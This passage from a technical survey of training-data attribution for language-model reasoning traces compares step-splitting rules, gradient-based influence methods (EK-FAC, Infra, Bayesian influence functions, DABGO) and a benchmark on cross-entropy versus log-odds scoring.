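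The test consisted of 1,080 responses, so this accuracy gap is just two answers. The gap was again two answers in a repeat of the comparison with GRPO. Marker words gave 64.63% accuracy and 3,427 tokens, and the confidence rule gave 64.81% and 3,405. The penalty was also half as strong with the confidence rule, so the boundaries weren't the only difference. The confidence rule needed extra filters because the model's confidence is often low at digits and single characters that don't begin a new step.

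Yang and colleagues found larger differences. Their method checks the model's confidence after each step and makes the model reconsider if its confidence has dropped. Cutting at every high-entropy token produced steps that were far too short, so they set a minimum step length of 200 tokens.

| Rule | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Blank lines | 67.06% |
| Single newlines | 65.95% |
| High entropy, at least 200 tokens | 63.06% |
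| Fixed windows of 256 to 2,048 tokens | 62.70% to 64.99% |

Most of the advantage of splitting at blank lines over splitting by entropy comes from GPQA, which supplies more than 60% of the questions. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, windows of 512 tokens did about as well as blank lines (82.97% against 82.86%). The boundaries also determine when the method interrupts the model, so blank lines may do well because they are good places to interrupt, whether or not each paragraph contains exactly one inference.

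Two other experiments suggest that uncertain tokens are not especially good boundaries. In *EntroCoT*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) divide training traces into pieces, keep the traces in which each added piece helps a smaller model reach the answer, and fine-tune a model on those. In one setting, average accuracy was 33.13% with random boundaries, 32.78% with high-entropy boundaries, and 35.19% with high-entropy boundaries that were forced to be far apart. The spaced version was best in all four settings they tried, but they didn't test evenly spaced boundaries that ignore entropy, so the spacing alone could explain the gain.

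In the other experiment, from *AdaptiveStep*, a scoring model chose the best of 64 solutions to each problem. Its choice was correct 90.45% of the time when it scored each solution at the low-confidence tokens, and 90.22% when it used five random positions. A second scoring model did slightly better with random positions. Both models had been trained with low-confidence boundaries, so these results only show that the positions made little difference at the scoring stage.

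None of these experiments measured attribution quality. Until one does, it makes sense to start with a rule that takes little compute and gives the same result every time, such as splitting at each blank line that follows the end of a sentence.

### One trace, three sets of steps

Suppose a model makes a mistake while solving (7 - 4) * 7 and then corrects it. The table divides the model's trace into five fragments, with blank lines after the first, second and fourth. It also gives invented influence scores for three training documents: the worksheet and the multiplication table from the earlier example, and a forum page where people correct their own mistakes.

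| Fragment | Tokens | Worksheet | Forum page | Multiplication table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "First, evaluate the parentheses:" | 6 | +0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| "7 - 4 = 3." | 8 | +0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| "Now add 7, which gives 10." | 9 | +0.40 | −0.06 | 0 |
| "Wait, it should be multiplied." | 6 | −0.10 | +0.30 | 0 |
| "3 * 7 = 21." | 8 | −0.08 | +0.02 | +0.20 |
| Total | 37 | +0.52 | +0.26 | +0.20 |

An analyst who wants to know why the model corrected itself would look at the step that contains "Wait". Each rule puts different text in that step.

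| Rule | Steps in the trace | Step containing "Wait" | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence ends | 4 | The correction alone | Forum page, +0.30 |
| Blank lines | 4 | The mistaken addition and the correction | Worksheet, +0.30 |
| Marker words | 2 | The correction and the multiplication | Forum page, +0.32 |

The worksheet makes the model's correction less likely, but when steps are split at blank lines, it seems to have taught the model to correct itself. Its high score comes entirely from the mistake, which is in the same paragraph as the correction. Splitting at marker words causes a similar problem for the multiplication table. The table ranks first for "3 * 7 = 21" when that equation is a separate step, but second, behind the forum page, when the step also includes the correction.

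The totals are the same under every rule, and an analyst who has a signed score for every token can group the scores in any way without computing new gradients. Scoring every token requires one test gradient per token, or 5,000 for a 5,000-token trace. It takes less computation to cut the trace at every boundary that any of the chosen rules would use, score those fragments, and add up the scores as needed. The five fragments in the table are enough for all three rules.

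The average score per token depends on the rule for splitting the text into steps. For the step containing "Wait", the forum page's average is 0.050 when steps are split at sentence ends, 0.016 at blank lines and 0.023 at marker words. The number of steps with a positive score also depends on the rule. The worksheet has a positive score on two of four steps with sentence ends, three of four with blank lines and one of two with marker words. Ranking steps by summed score also tends to favour long steps.

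The choice of boundary affects deletion tests even more. Suppose the trace is a fine-tuning example, and the analyst removes the step containing "Wait" and retrains the model. If steps are split at sentence ends, the remaining text jumps from "which gives 10" to "3 * 7 = 21" without explanation. If they are split at blank lines, the deletion also removes the mistake, leaving a clean solution. If they are split at marker words, it removes both the correction and the multiplication, so the reasoning stops at the wrong result. These are three different experiments, and adding up token scores can't replace any of them.

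### Steps that are hard to separate

Some inferences take several sentences. A model might state a rule, check that it applies, and then use it. The scores for these sentences can be added together if the sentences are adjacent, but a premise from twenty paragraphs earlier can't be part of the same contiguous step. It remains in the prefix, so only the total effect would include a document's influence on that premise.

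One sentence can also contain two inferences, as in "Since 7 - 4 = 3, the answer is 3 * 7 = 21." Splitting the text at sentence ends, blank lines or the usual marker words doesn't separate them. With token scores, the sentence can be divided at the comma afterwards, but a person or program has to notice that it needs dividing.

Abandoned attempts should stay in the trace, because removing them would change the prefix of every later step. Labeling them helps, since an average over all steps can otherwise be misleading. Belkhiter and colleagues found that when models solved a problem correctly, they typically reached the answer within the first third of their steps. The later steps were more likely to verify the answer or restate the conclusion. A training document's average influence score could therefore reflect how the model learned to check answers more than how it learned to find them.

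Labeling steps by type also adds uncertainty. Belkhiter and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini sort 1,000 steps into types such as exploration and verification. They measured agreement between sets of labels with kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Kappa was 0.78 between repeated runs of GPT-4o-mini, but 0.60 between GPT-4o-mini and the larger GPT-4o, and only 0.39 between GPT-4o-mini and another model, Mixtral.

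Training documents often look nothing like the generated trace. A textbook may put a whole solution in one paragraph, and text extraction may remove a web page's line breaks. Textbooks also rarely contain "Hmm", so a marker-word rule would treat many entire chapters as single steps. Confidence rules can divide any text, but a threshold chosen for the model's own writing would probably produce far more boundaries in human writing, which is harder for the model to predict.

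An analyst can split training documents and reasoning traces by different rules, such as sentences for a textbook and paragraphs for a trace, because the score for a training segment and a generated step is valid however each was cut. But training segments should be roughly similar in length if they will be ranked together. Otherwise, a document with few line breaks may rank highly just because its segments are long.

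### Checking the result with a second rule

An analyst should report the exact rule for each side, including any merging or minimum length and which step receives the marker or low-confidence token. They should also report the number of steps and their typical length, since splitting on blank lines can produce steps of 39 tokens or 310. They should repeat the main results with a second rule that could give a different answer.

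Gwak, Son and Kim (2025), in *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning*, show how the choice of step boundaries can change a result. When they split traces into steps at blank lines, traces were more often correct if entropy changed smoothly from one step to the next but varied a lot over the whole trace. When they repeated the analysis with fixed windows of 2,048 tokens, choosing the smoothest traces gave the same accuracy as choosing the least smooth ones in all nine combinations of model and benchmark.

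Gwak and colleagues treat this as support for their finding, but the test probably couldn't have contradicted it. They measure smoothness by counting changes that are more than three standard deviations from the average change. With ten or fewer changes, none can mathematically be that far away. A trace would need at least 12 windows, or more than 22,528 tokens, to have one such change. All shorter traces score zero, so the measure can't distinguish between them.

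Their second check used marker words and was more informative. The result for smooth changes held in seven of the nine combinations. The result for variation over the whole trace held in only four, with two ties and three reversals. Some of these reversals could be chance, since each benchmark had 30 problems. Still, the whole-trace result depends more on how the traces were divided.

For attribution, the simplest check is whether the same training documents rank highest for the same piece of text under each splitting rule. In the example above, the worksheet has the highest total under every rule. It seems to have taught the model to correct itself only when the steps are split at blank lines, and the score for the correction alone shows that this is false.

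## How do gradient methods score a single step?

A gradient method that scores a whole response can also score one step of it. The analyst gives the model the text up to the end of the step and computes the loss on the step's tokens only. Grosse and colleagues do nearly the same thing when they explain the log-probability of a completion given a prompt. For a reasoning step, the text before the step serves as the prompt and the step itself as the completion. This divides the response into steps but leaves each training document whole, with a single score for each step.

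### From a step to a ranking

Suppose an analyst wants to know which training documents made "3 * 7 = 21" likely in the trace for (7 - 4) * 7. With EK-FAC, the procedure is:

1. Mark where the step begins and ends.
2. Give the model the question, the earlier steps and the step itself, exactly as they appeared. Leave out the text after the step, which can't affect the step's probability.
3. Add up the log-probabilities of the step's tokens, and ignore how well the model predicts the question and the earlier steps.
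4. Take the gradient of this sum with respect to the parameters.
5. Multiply the gradient by the inverse of the approximate Hessian. This is the curvature correction.
6. For each candidate training document, compute the gradient of its loss, take the dot product with the corrected gradient, and reverse the sign.
7. Sort the documents by score.

An off-by-one error can easily select the wrong tokens. The model predicts each token at the position before it, so it predicts the "3" in "3 * 7 = 21" at the last position of the prefix. A program that selects the outputs at the step's positions would miss this "3" and include the token after "21".

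The gradient for a training example should be computed with the same loss that was used in training. For fine-tuning examples, Kim and colleagues compute the loss only on the answer, so the gradient is the update that the example would contribute during instruction tuning. For a pretraining document, the loss normally covers all of the tokens.

The curvature correction can change how documents rank. In an invented model with two parameters, the gradient of the step's log-probability is (0.6, 0.2). Document P has the loss gradient (−1, 0) and document Q has (0, −0.5). Without the correction, P scores 0.6 and Q scores 0.1. If the training loss has a curvature of 4 along the first parameter and 0.5 along the second, dividing the step's gradient by these values gives (0.15, 0.4), so P scores 0.15 and Q scores 0.20.

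In practice, analysts add a small constant, called damping, to every curvature value, because the correction would otherwise become very large in directions where the loss is almost flat. With damping of 0.5 in this example, P scores 0.13 and Q scores 0.10, so P ranks first again. Analysts should therefore report the damping value with the ranking.

### The cost of scoring many steps

Fitting EK-FAC takes a lot of compute, but Grosse and colleagues do it only once per model. Correcting the gradient of each new query then takes little compute, and most of the remaining work is computing the training gradients. Each reasoning step is a new query, so scoring a 50-step trace one step at a time would take 50 passes over the candidate training data.

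A document's training gradient is the same for every query, so Grosse and colleagues keep the corrected gradients of many queries in memory, compute each training gradient once, and compare it with all of them before moving on to the next document. This batching allows a single pass over the documents to score all 50 steps.

The query gradients are hard to fit into memory. For a model with 7 billion parameters, one gradient takes 14 gigabytes at two bytes per number, so 50 steps would need 700 gigabytes. Grosse and colleagues compress each layer's gradient matrix into the product of two thin matrices, which keeps only its 32 strongest patterns. This reduces a matrix with 4,000 rows and 16,000 columns from 64 million numbers to 640,000. The compression barely changed the influence scores in their tests on a 52-billion-parameter model, and it let them hold hundreds of query gradients in memory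 at once.

Compression may work less well for steps late in a long trace. Before the curvature correction, the rank of a gradient matrix is at most the number of tokens in the text, and compression was tested on queries much shorter than a typical reasoning trace. The gradient for a ten-token step that follows 5,000 tokens includes contributions from all those earlier positions. It would make sense to compare compressed and full scores on a few late steps first.

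Another way to save compute is to search fewer documents. Grosse and colleagues also tried a keyword filter that kept the 10,000 documents with the most relevant words for each query. But they warn that the filter misses documents related to the query only at an abstract level, and that it makes queries hard to compare. Two steps may have different top documents because the filter chose different candidates for them. Using the same candidates for every step in the trace avoids this second problem.

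An analyst who expects many queries can instead store compressed training gradients, so that each new step needs only a search of the stored gradients. Kreer and colleagues note that Chang and colleagues' method, TrackStar, needs up to 87 terabytes of storage for a corpus such as C4. Kaissis and colleagues reduce memory use during the calculation by producing small random summaries of the gradients without forming each example's full gradient.

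Formulas that need less compute can also work well. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) traces behaviour to directions inside a model that represent a concept, instead of to individual test examples. It reports that simple first-order approximations match or outperform standard influence functions and run more than 20 times faster. The approximations get worse under large distribution shifts, which could be a problem when the documents are web pages and the step comes from a long reasoning trace.

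### Infra

Kou and colleagues divide the training side instead. Their method, Infra (Influence-based Reasoning Attribution), estimates which examples, sentences and tokens in fine-tuning data improve a model's mathematics and coding. Ideally they would measure the effect on accuracy, but accuracy has no useful gradient. A tiny change to the parameters usually leaves every right answer right and every wrong answer wrong. They therefore use the average log-probability of $n$ correct answers:

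$$f(\theta) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid x_i; \theta),$$

where $x_i$ is a problem and $y_i$ is a correct answer to it. They set $n$ to 100 and sampled the answers at random from problems that the model had solved.

The scores depend heavily on this sample. When it was cut from 100 answers to 50, the new ranking of the training examples correlated with the original ranking at 0.70 for mathematics and 0.60 for code. With 10 answers, the correlations were 0.52 and 0.51. Even a correlation of 0.6 or 0.7 allows many examples to change rank, though Kou and colleagues consider these results robust.

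They applied Infra to two fine-tuned models:

| | Short answers | Long traces |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 3 8B Base | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
| Training data | 100,000 mathematics examples from MetaMathQA and 75,000 coding examples from OSS-Instruct | Bespoke-Stratos-17k, with about 17,000 questions and traces distilled from DeepSeek-R1 |
| Benchmarks | GSM8K and MBPP | AIME 2024 and 2025, MATH500 and LiveCodeBench |

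They estimated the curvature by fitting EK-FAC on the full fine-tuning set, cutting off each sequence at 4,096 tokens to save memory. Like Grosse and colleagues, they included only the multilayer perceptrons, which process each position separately. They treated the attention layers, which move information between positions, as fixed. This omission is notable for reasoning because a step often depends on numbers from much earlier in the trace.

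When whole examples were scored, hard mathematics problems had the highest scores for mathematics and also helped with code. Easy coding problems helped most with code. Kou and colleagues tested this by replacing easy mathematics problems with hard ones and hard coding problems with easy ones. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 10% to 20% on AIME 2024, or three more problems out of 30, and from 33.8% to 35.3% on LiveCodeBench.

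They also tried the opposite replacement and describe it as the worst mixture. It scored lowest on MATH500 and LiveCodeBench, but on AIME it scored higher than the original data (13.0% against 10.0% in 2024, and 10.0% against 6.7% in 2025). The AIME results give little support to the idea that difficulty caused the improvement.

#### Sentence scores

To score a sentence $y$ in a training example $z$, Infra deletes it and computes the example's influence again. The sentence's score is the difference:

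$$\mathcal{I}_f(y) = \mathcal{I}_f(z) - \mathcal{I}_f(z^{\setminus y}).$$

Here $z^{\setminus y}$ is the example without the sentence. This doesn't require retraining, because both terms use the parameters of the same finished model.

Kou and colleagues were especially interested in exploration, where a trace reaches a correct answer and then looks for another approach. Other researchers often treat this as wasted effort. In one example, deleting the exploration sentences lowered the trace's influence on both mathematics and code more than deleting the sentences that checked the work.

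They then tested this by retraining. They had GPT-4o cut the exploration out of the whole dataset and fine-tuned the model on what was left. Accuracy fell from 77.2% to 73.8% on MATH500, or 17 problems out of 500, and from 33.8% to 32.0% on LiveCodeBench, or about 7 out of 400. Both drops are in the direction the influence scores predict. However, the cuts also shortened the traces, and without a control that removes the same amount of other text, we can't tell whether accuracy fell because the traces lost exploration or because they were shorter. The difference on LiveCodeBench is also small enough that another training run might not reproduce it.

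They also compared average scores for five kinds of behaviour, which another language model identified. Backtracking, or abandoning an approach that isn't working, mattered most for mathematics, and setting subgoals mattered more for code. These averages are less reliable than the retraining result because the model may have labelled the behaviours wrongly. In the instructions for finding exploration, the model is told that exploration differs from backtracking, but is then asked for the number of "distinct backtracking instances".

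#### Token scores

The token score is the part of the training gradient that comes from predicting one token. Kou and colleagues computed it for each token in the 100 most influential examples and highlighted the top 5%. In mathematics, these were mostly connectives such as "Wait", "However" and "Therefore". In code, they were mostly syntax and formatting, such as function definitions, headings and the markers around code blocks. Openings such as "Okay, so I" also scored highly.

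Infra divides the training traces but measures their effect on correct answers as a whole, so it can't explain why a model wrote "3 * 7 = 21" in a particular trace. The formulas could be applied to that step by setting $f$ to its log-probability given its prefix. The sentence and token scores would then link parts of a training trace to one generated step. This would be a new experiment, though, and the exploration and connective results might not hold there.

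### Why deletion and token scores differ

Most training tokens serve both as targets that the model learns to predict and as context for later tokens. The token score covers only a token's role as a target, while deleting a sentence removes its tokens from both roles.

We can write the difference exactly if the training loss is a sum over tokens. Let $T_j$ be the score of sentence $j$ from its role as a target, and let $T'_j$ be the same score after deleting sentence $y$. Earlier sentences keep their context, so their scores cancel out, leaving

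$$\mathcal{I}_f(z) - \mathcal{I}_f(z^{\setminus y}) = T_y + \sum_{j \text{ after } y} (T_j - T'_j).$$

The first term on the right is the sum of the token scores in the deleted sentence. The other terms measure how deleting the sentence changes what the model would learn from the rest of the text.

Suppose a training trace contains the sentences "Now add 7, which gives 10", "Wait, it should be multiplied" and "3 * 7 = 21", and an analyst wants to explain a similar correction in a generated trace. In this invented example, the "Wait" sentence has a token score of +0.30 and the multiplication has +0.05. If we delete the "Wait" sentence, the multiplication follows the wrong sum. The model gives it a low probability there, so its gradient is larger. Training on it then also teaches the model to abandon the sum, so the multiplication's score might rise to +0.20. The deletion score would be 0.30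 + 0.05 − 0.20 = +0.15, half the token score.

In this case, deletion makes the "Wait" sentence seem less important because the remaining text, though unnatural, teaches something similar. In other cases, the rest of the trace might teach nothing useful without the deleted sentence, so the sentence's deletion score would be higher than its token score. Replacing the sentence with a plausible alternative would keep the text natural, but the score would then depend on the alternative.

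Grosse and colleagues tried to measure the two roles separately. They erased a token as a target by setting its contribution to the loss to zero, and as context by replacing its embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token to the model, with zeros. They weren't satisfied with this. Zeroing the embedding may well have the same problem as deletion, since the model is unlikely to have learned to handle such an input.

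The usual token heatmaps from gradient methods split the training gradient by the position where each part of the update happens. In "President George Washington", the heatmap highlights "President" when the useful lesson is predicting "George". The update at each position also depends on the tokens before it and on the predictions after it. If the network gathers information at a punctuation mark, for example, that mark could score high even though replacing it would change little. Grosse and colleagues used the heatmaps to find the important part of a document, but learned little from whether single tokens had positive or negative scores.

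A training token's influence can depend heavily on its context. Grosse and colleagues measured the influence of a training text on a query that asked the model to translate English into Mandarin. The influence was 0.116 when each English sentence came before its Mandarin translation, 0.030 when the order was reversed, and 0.020 when the text contained only the Mandarin sentences. The Mandarin tokens were targets in all three versions, but they seem to have had most of their effect when the English came first as context. Similarly, a worksheet line such as "4 + 2 = 6" might teach a reasoning step only because of the line before it, even though a token score would assign none of that effect to the earlier line.

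### Bayesian influence functions

The token-by-token scores of Kreer and colleagues come from Bayesian influence functions, which don't need a separate gradient for each token. The calculation has four parts:

1. Start from the trained parameters and take an ordinary training update on a small batch of data.
2. Add random noise, and pull the parameters slightly back towards their trained values so that they don't wander too far.
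3. Run the model on every candidate training text and every test text, and record the loss on each token. Then make the next noisy update from wherever the parameters are now, and continue until there are several thousand recordings.
4. For each training token and test token, compute the covariance of the two recorded losses.

The noisy updates visit parameter settings near the trained model, and settings with a low training loss come up more often. If a training token gets more weight, settings with a low loss on that token become more common. The average loss on a test token then falls if its own loss is also low in those settings. The rate at which it falls is exactly the covariance:

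$$\text{score}(t, u) = \text{Cov}\big(\ell_t(\theta), \ell_u(\theta)\big),$$

where $\ell_t$ and $\ell_u$ are the losses on the training token and the test token. If the loss surface around the trained parameters is shaped like a bowl, the main part of this score is the usual influence formula with damping. The covariance can also pick up effects that a single gradient would miss.

An analyst who only needs scores for steps doesn't have to store all the token pairs. The analyst can sum the losses on "3 * 7 = 21" after each move, do the same for each line of a worksheet, and compute one covariance for each pair of line and step. But a token's loss measures only how well the model predicts that token, so these scores still leave out its role as context.

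The method is fast when there are few texts. Kreer and colleagues compared it with EK-FAC on 400 training sequences and 18 queries, across a range of model sizes. For the largest models, the method was about 100 times faster, mainly because it doesn't require fitting curvature. EK-FAC takes less time when one fit is reused for many queries.

Searching a large corpus with Bayesian influence functions would take far too much compute, because each of the 2,000 moves in that comparison requires another run through all the texts. For 5 million documents, this means 10 billion runs of the model, compared with 5 million gradient computations for EK-FAC with batching. A gradient takes about as much compute as three runs, so the Bayesian method would need several hundred times more compute. A sensible compromise would be to find a few hundred documents with EK-FAC, then use Bayesian influence functions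 to link their lines to individual steps.

Kreer and colleagues tested their method, Bayesian influence functions, by retraining models on random subsets of the data and measuring how well the method's scores predicted the resulting losses. On small image classifiers, it did about as well as EK-FAC. They then fine-tuned a language model with 14 million parameters 100 times, each time on a random half of 4,096 Wikipedia sequences. The average correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.110 for Bayesian influence functions, 0.221 for EK-FAC and 0.198 for a plain dot product of gradients.

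The result for language is weak, especially since 0.110 was the best value after a wide search over settings. Kreer and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of sampling parameters well in language models and expect better samplers to close the gap. The comparison may be uneven, because most of their language experiments varied only the attention weights, which EK-FAC leaves out. The test also used losses on whole sequences, so it doesn't show whether the scores for individual tokens are accurate.

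### Bidirectional gradient optimization

*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* reverses the calculation. Its method, DABGO, briefly trains the model on the generated text and then measures how the model's predictions of the training data change.

DABGO makes two copies of the finished model. It updates one copy ten times to make the generated text more likely, and the other ten times to make it less likely. Both times, it makes smaller changes to parameters that matter more for the training data, so that the copies don't lose too much of what the model has learned. It then computes the loss on every training text under both copies and ranks the texts by the absolute difference between the two losses. Its token scores come from the same comparison.

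This works because influence is roughly symmetrical. If a small update on a worksheet makes a step more likely, then a small update on the step should make the worksheet more likely. Let $s$ be the generated text, $z$ a training text, $F$ the matrix that protects the important parameters and $\epsilon$ the size of the update. For small updates, the difference between the two losses on $z$ is approximately

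$$2\epsilon \, \nabla L(z)^\top F^{-1} \nabla L(s).$$

Apart from the factor of $2\epsilon$, this is an influence score with $F$ in place of the Hessian, although DABGO discards its sign.

The published experiments are small and use two GPT-2-type models, one trained on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia abstracts and the other on 2 million tokens of Project Gutenberg books. For each generated text, the experiments updated the original model once on the ten highest-ranked training texts and measured how much the probability of the generated text changed.

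| Method | Wikipedia | Gutenberg |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 8.8% | 50.0% |
| TrackStar | 8.9% | 56.2% |
| BM25 (keyword search) | 57.0% | 103.0% |
| Gecko (search by similarity of meaning) | 29.9% | 215.8% |
| DABGO | 77.7% | 355.1% |

DABGO didn't perform best at every list length. BM25 was better on Wikipedia when the list had only one text, and Gecko was better on Gutenberg for lists of one, three and seven. The comparison also somewhat favours DABGO, because it counts both rises and falls in probability as successes, and DABGO's own score ignores direction too. On Gutenberg, even randomly chosen texts changed the probability by half.

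Using both copies worked better than using only one. With lists of three Wikipedia texts, the average change was 101.2% for the full method, 83.4% with only the updates away from the generated text, and 22.5% with only the updates towards it.

A retraining experiment on the Gutenberg model gives stronger evidence. The 20, 50 or 100 highest-ranked training texts for four generated texts were removed, and the model was retrained from scratch. Loss on the generated texts was consistently higher after removing DABGO's choices than after removing the other three methods' choices. In this test, a fall in loss would have been evidence against DABGO.

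DABGO could score a reasoning step if its updates used only the loss on the step's tokens, with the prefix as context. But each step would need its own two copies of the model, and each copy would process the whole training corpus. A 50-step trace would take 100 passes without gradients, which is about as much compute as 33 passes with gradients. EK-FAC with batching needs only one pass with gradients. DABGO is more practical for a single important step and a small fine-tuning set. Its token scores would take no extra passes, but they would miss context in the same way as the other token scores. The retraining experiment didn't test them because it removed whole training texts.

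## What does one score per example hide?

A single score for a training document and a response can hide information through dilution or cancellation. Dilution happens when the few tokens in the document that teach a relevant fact are obscured by hundreds that don't. Cancellation happens when the document's positive and negative effects on different steps of the response add up to nearly zero, as with the worksheet in the three-document example. Researchers have measured dilution in a controlled experiment, but there is little evidence of how often cancellation happens in practice.

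### A benchmark of invented facts

Earlier tests disagree about whether gradient methods or keyword search are better at finding the documents behind a model's answer. The tests use different corpora, questions and tasks, so it is hard to say why they disagree. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* introduces the Controlled Attribution Benchmark, which is meant to vary one property of the training data at a time. The benchmark uses Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with about 4 billion parameters, fine-tuned on facts that appear only in the benchmark's documents.

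In the main task, each fact links an invented function to an invented value. For example, a function f7 might return v7 for every whole number. Both names are new tokens in the model's vocabulary, so only the documents about f7 could have taught the model this link. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the documents, which are about 250 tokens each and span seven genres, including tutorials and cheat sheets. The test question, such as "The output of f7(67) is", uses a wording and a range of inputs that don't appear in the documents.

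Each attribution method ranks all training documents by their score on the answer. If N documents state the fact, recall is the share of them that appear in the top N. With 50 facts, a random ranking has a recall of 0.02.

| Documents per fact | TRAK | EK-FAC | Dot product of gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| 30 | 0.08 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
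| 50 | 0.07 | 0.45 | 0.11 |

TRAK, a gradient method, first compresses each gradient with a random projection, here to 4,000 numbers. This compression causes some of its large drop in recall. With about 127,000 numbers per gradient, its recall fell only from 0.97 to 0.51. EK-FAC used uncompressed gradients and still lost about a third of its recall.

In rows with more documents per fact, the model also sees each document fewer times. Training always takes about 1,000 updates, so the model sees each document 200 times when there is one per fact, but only 4 times when there are 50. The documents don't get longer as their number grows, so averaging over a document's tokens can't explain the downward trend on its own.

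A second version of the task adds one distractor to the training set for every real document. Each distractor is a line of about 12 tokens, such as "The output of g7(45) is v7", that copies the form of the question and ends in the right value but concerns a different function. With distractors, TRAK's recall dropped to about zero, and EK-FAC's averaged 0.06.

A high score for a distractor wouldn't be a mistake if the distractor did make v7 more likely after that wording. But as a group, the distractors seem to have made the right answers less likely. With five or more documents per fact, the models trained without distractors answered every question correctly, while those trained with them answered 78% to 99% correctly.

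### Why confident predictions get small scores

The usual training loss for a token with probability $p$ is $-\log p$, known as cross-entropy. An alternative is the negative log-odds, $-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which compares the probability of the token with that of all the other tokens together. The derivatives of the two losses with respect to $p$ are $-\frac{1}{p}$ and $-\frac{1}{p(1-p)}$, so

$$\nabla L_{\text{cross-entropy}} = (1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{log-odds}}.$$

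The cross-entropy and log-odds gradients point in the same direction, but the cross-entropy gradient shrinks as the model becomes more confident. It is 0.5 times the log-odds gradient for a token with a probability of 50%, and 0.01 times for one with a probability of 99%. If the two tokens' log-odds gradients are equally long, the confident token's cross-entropy gradient is 50 times shorter.

This is a problem for attribution because a model often becomes confident about the tokens it learned from. After many passes over a multiplication table, it may give the "21" in "3 * 7 = 21" a probability of 99.9%. That token then has almost no gradient, while an unpredictable adjective in the table's introduction has a large one.

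An invented example shows how the loss and the averaging interact. Two documents have 200 tokens each. The source document contains five tokens that state the fact, each with a probability of 99% and a log-odds score of 8. Its other 195 tokens each have a probability of 50%, and their log-odds scores add up to −4. In the unrelated document, every token has a probability of 50%, and the log-odds scores add up to +4. In each document, the five highest log-odds scores among the 50% tokens are all 1.

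| Scoring rule | Source document | Unrelated document |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, average of all tokens | −0.008 | 0.010 |
| Cross-entropy, average of top five | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Log-odds, average of all tokens | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Log-odds, average of top five | 8.0 | 1.0 |

With ordinary scoring, the unrelated document ranks first. Keeping only the five highest-scoring tokens doesn't help under cross-entropy, because the five tokens that state the fact score just 0.08 each and are left out. Those tokens are in the top five when scored with log-odds.

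### What the two changes achieve

The benchmark shows a similar pattern. These are the recall values for the dot product of gradients on one model, with distractors and 50 documents per fact:

| Loss for the training documents | All tokens | Top 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Log-odds | 0.35 | 1.00 |

Together, the two changes raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points for six gradient methods, averaged over all tasks and settings. They also changed which tokens ranked highest. Without distractors, tokens that state the answer were 5 to 11 times as common in the top ten as in the whole document under log-odds, but at most 1.3 times as common under cross-entropy.

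The change of loss accounts for most of the improvement when there are no distractors. With log-odds scores averaged over every token, the dot product already had a mean recall of 0.99.

With distractors, much of the remaining problem comes from dividing by length. One strong token raises the average over 12 tokens far more than the average over 240. Summing the log-odds scores instead raises mean recall from 0.05 to 0.85 for the dot product and from 0.18 to 0.99 for EK-FAC. Selecting the top ten tokens also removes the advantage of short documents, but summing alone gives most of the benefit.

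A log-odds score measures something slightly different from the influence score defined earlier. The model was trained with cross-entropy, so giving a little more weight to a token it already predicts with 99% confidence would change it very little. But removing the document before training could change the model a lot, because it wasn't confident then. Log-odds gradients may come closer to the effect of removal because they don't depend on how confident the model has since become.

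### Where the repair works less well

A second task in the benchmark is closer to reasoning. Each fact is a rule that sends a kind of object to one of two queues, Cedar or Birch, depending on one of the object's four properties. A training document states the rule and lists eight worked cases. The question describes an object with a new name and a new combination of properties, so the model has to apply the rule.

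With ordinary scoring, no gradient method had a recall above 0.32 on this task. Log-odds scores on the top ten tokens raised EK-FAC's average recall from 0.19 to 0.55 and the dot product's from 0.04 to 0.31. One document that taught the right rule moved from 1,499th out of 1,500 to 12th. Recall was still far below the near-perfect results for the invented functions.

BM25, the keyword search, had a recall of 1.00 on this task and on the functions without distractors, and between 0.89 and 1.00 on the functions with them. The documents share rare words with the questions, such as the function's name or the object's properties, which makes the benchmark easy for keyword search. A reasoning step such as "7 - 4 = 3" may share no rare words with its source, only terms that also appear on a huge number of other pages.

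The test on real facts used a different model, mT5-small, with 300 million parameters. It trained on 1.56 million examples from a public fact-tracing dataset called FTRACE-TREX. For 50 facts that the model had learned, each method chose 11,522 training examples to remove. Retraining without them, with eight random seeds for each gradient method, gave these drops in accuracy on the 50 facts, in percentage points:

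| Method | Original score | Log-odds, all tokens | Log-odds, top 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 8 | 40 | not available |
| EK-FAC | 30 | 44 | 46 |
| Dot product | 7 | 22 | 23 |

Changing the loss helped all three methods. Selecting the top tokens made little difference, perhaps because the useful signal in these short examples isn't so concentrated. The result is stronger evidence than recall on invented facts because it measures the effect of removing the data.

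As in Chang and colleagues' comparison, the documents that state a fact were often not the ones the model depended on. Removing the examples BM25 chose lowered accuracy by only 15 points, even though they included 76% of the examples that annotators had linked to the 50 facts. Removing every annotated example lowered it by 9 points.

Removing the examples chosen by log-odds also lowered accuracy on other facts of the same type by 8 to 15 points, so some of those examples probably taught the model a general pattern of answering. The highest-ranked documents for a reasoning step could likewise include many that teach how such steps usually look.

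### Applying this to a whole step

The controlled benchmark only tests one-token answers, and *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* lists longer outputs and multi-step reasoning as future work. For a one-token answer, switching the loss from cross-entropy to log-odds multiplies the test gradient by a constant, so it can't change how the training documents rank. The switch can change the ranking when the answer has several tokens.

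Suppose a model writes "3 * 7 = 21" after the parentheses, giving "\*" a probability of 60% and "21" a probability of 99.9%. Under cross-entropy, the factor is 0.4 for "\*" and 0.001 for "21", so the step's score mostly reflects the model's choice to multiply. Under log-odds, both tokens count fully, and the documents that taught the model that 3 times 7 is 21 become much more prominent. Analysts who want to trace the choice to multiply may therefore prefer cross-entropy on the test side, even if they use log-odds for the training documents.

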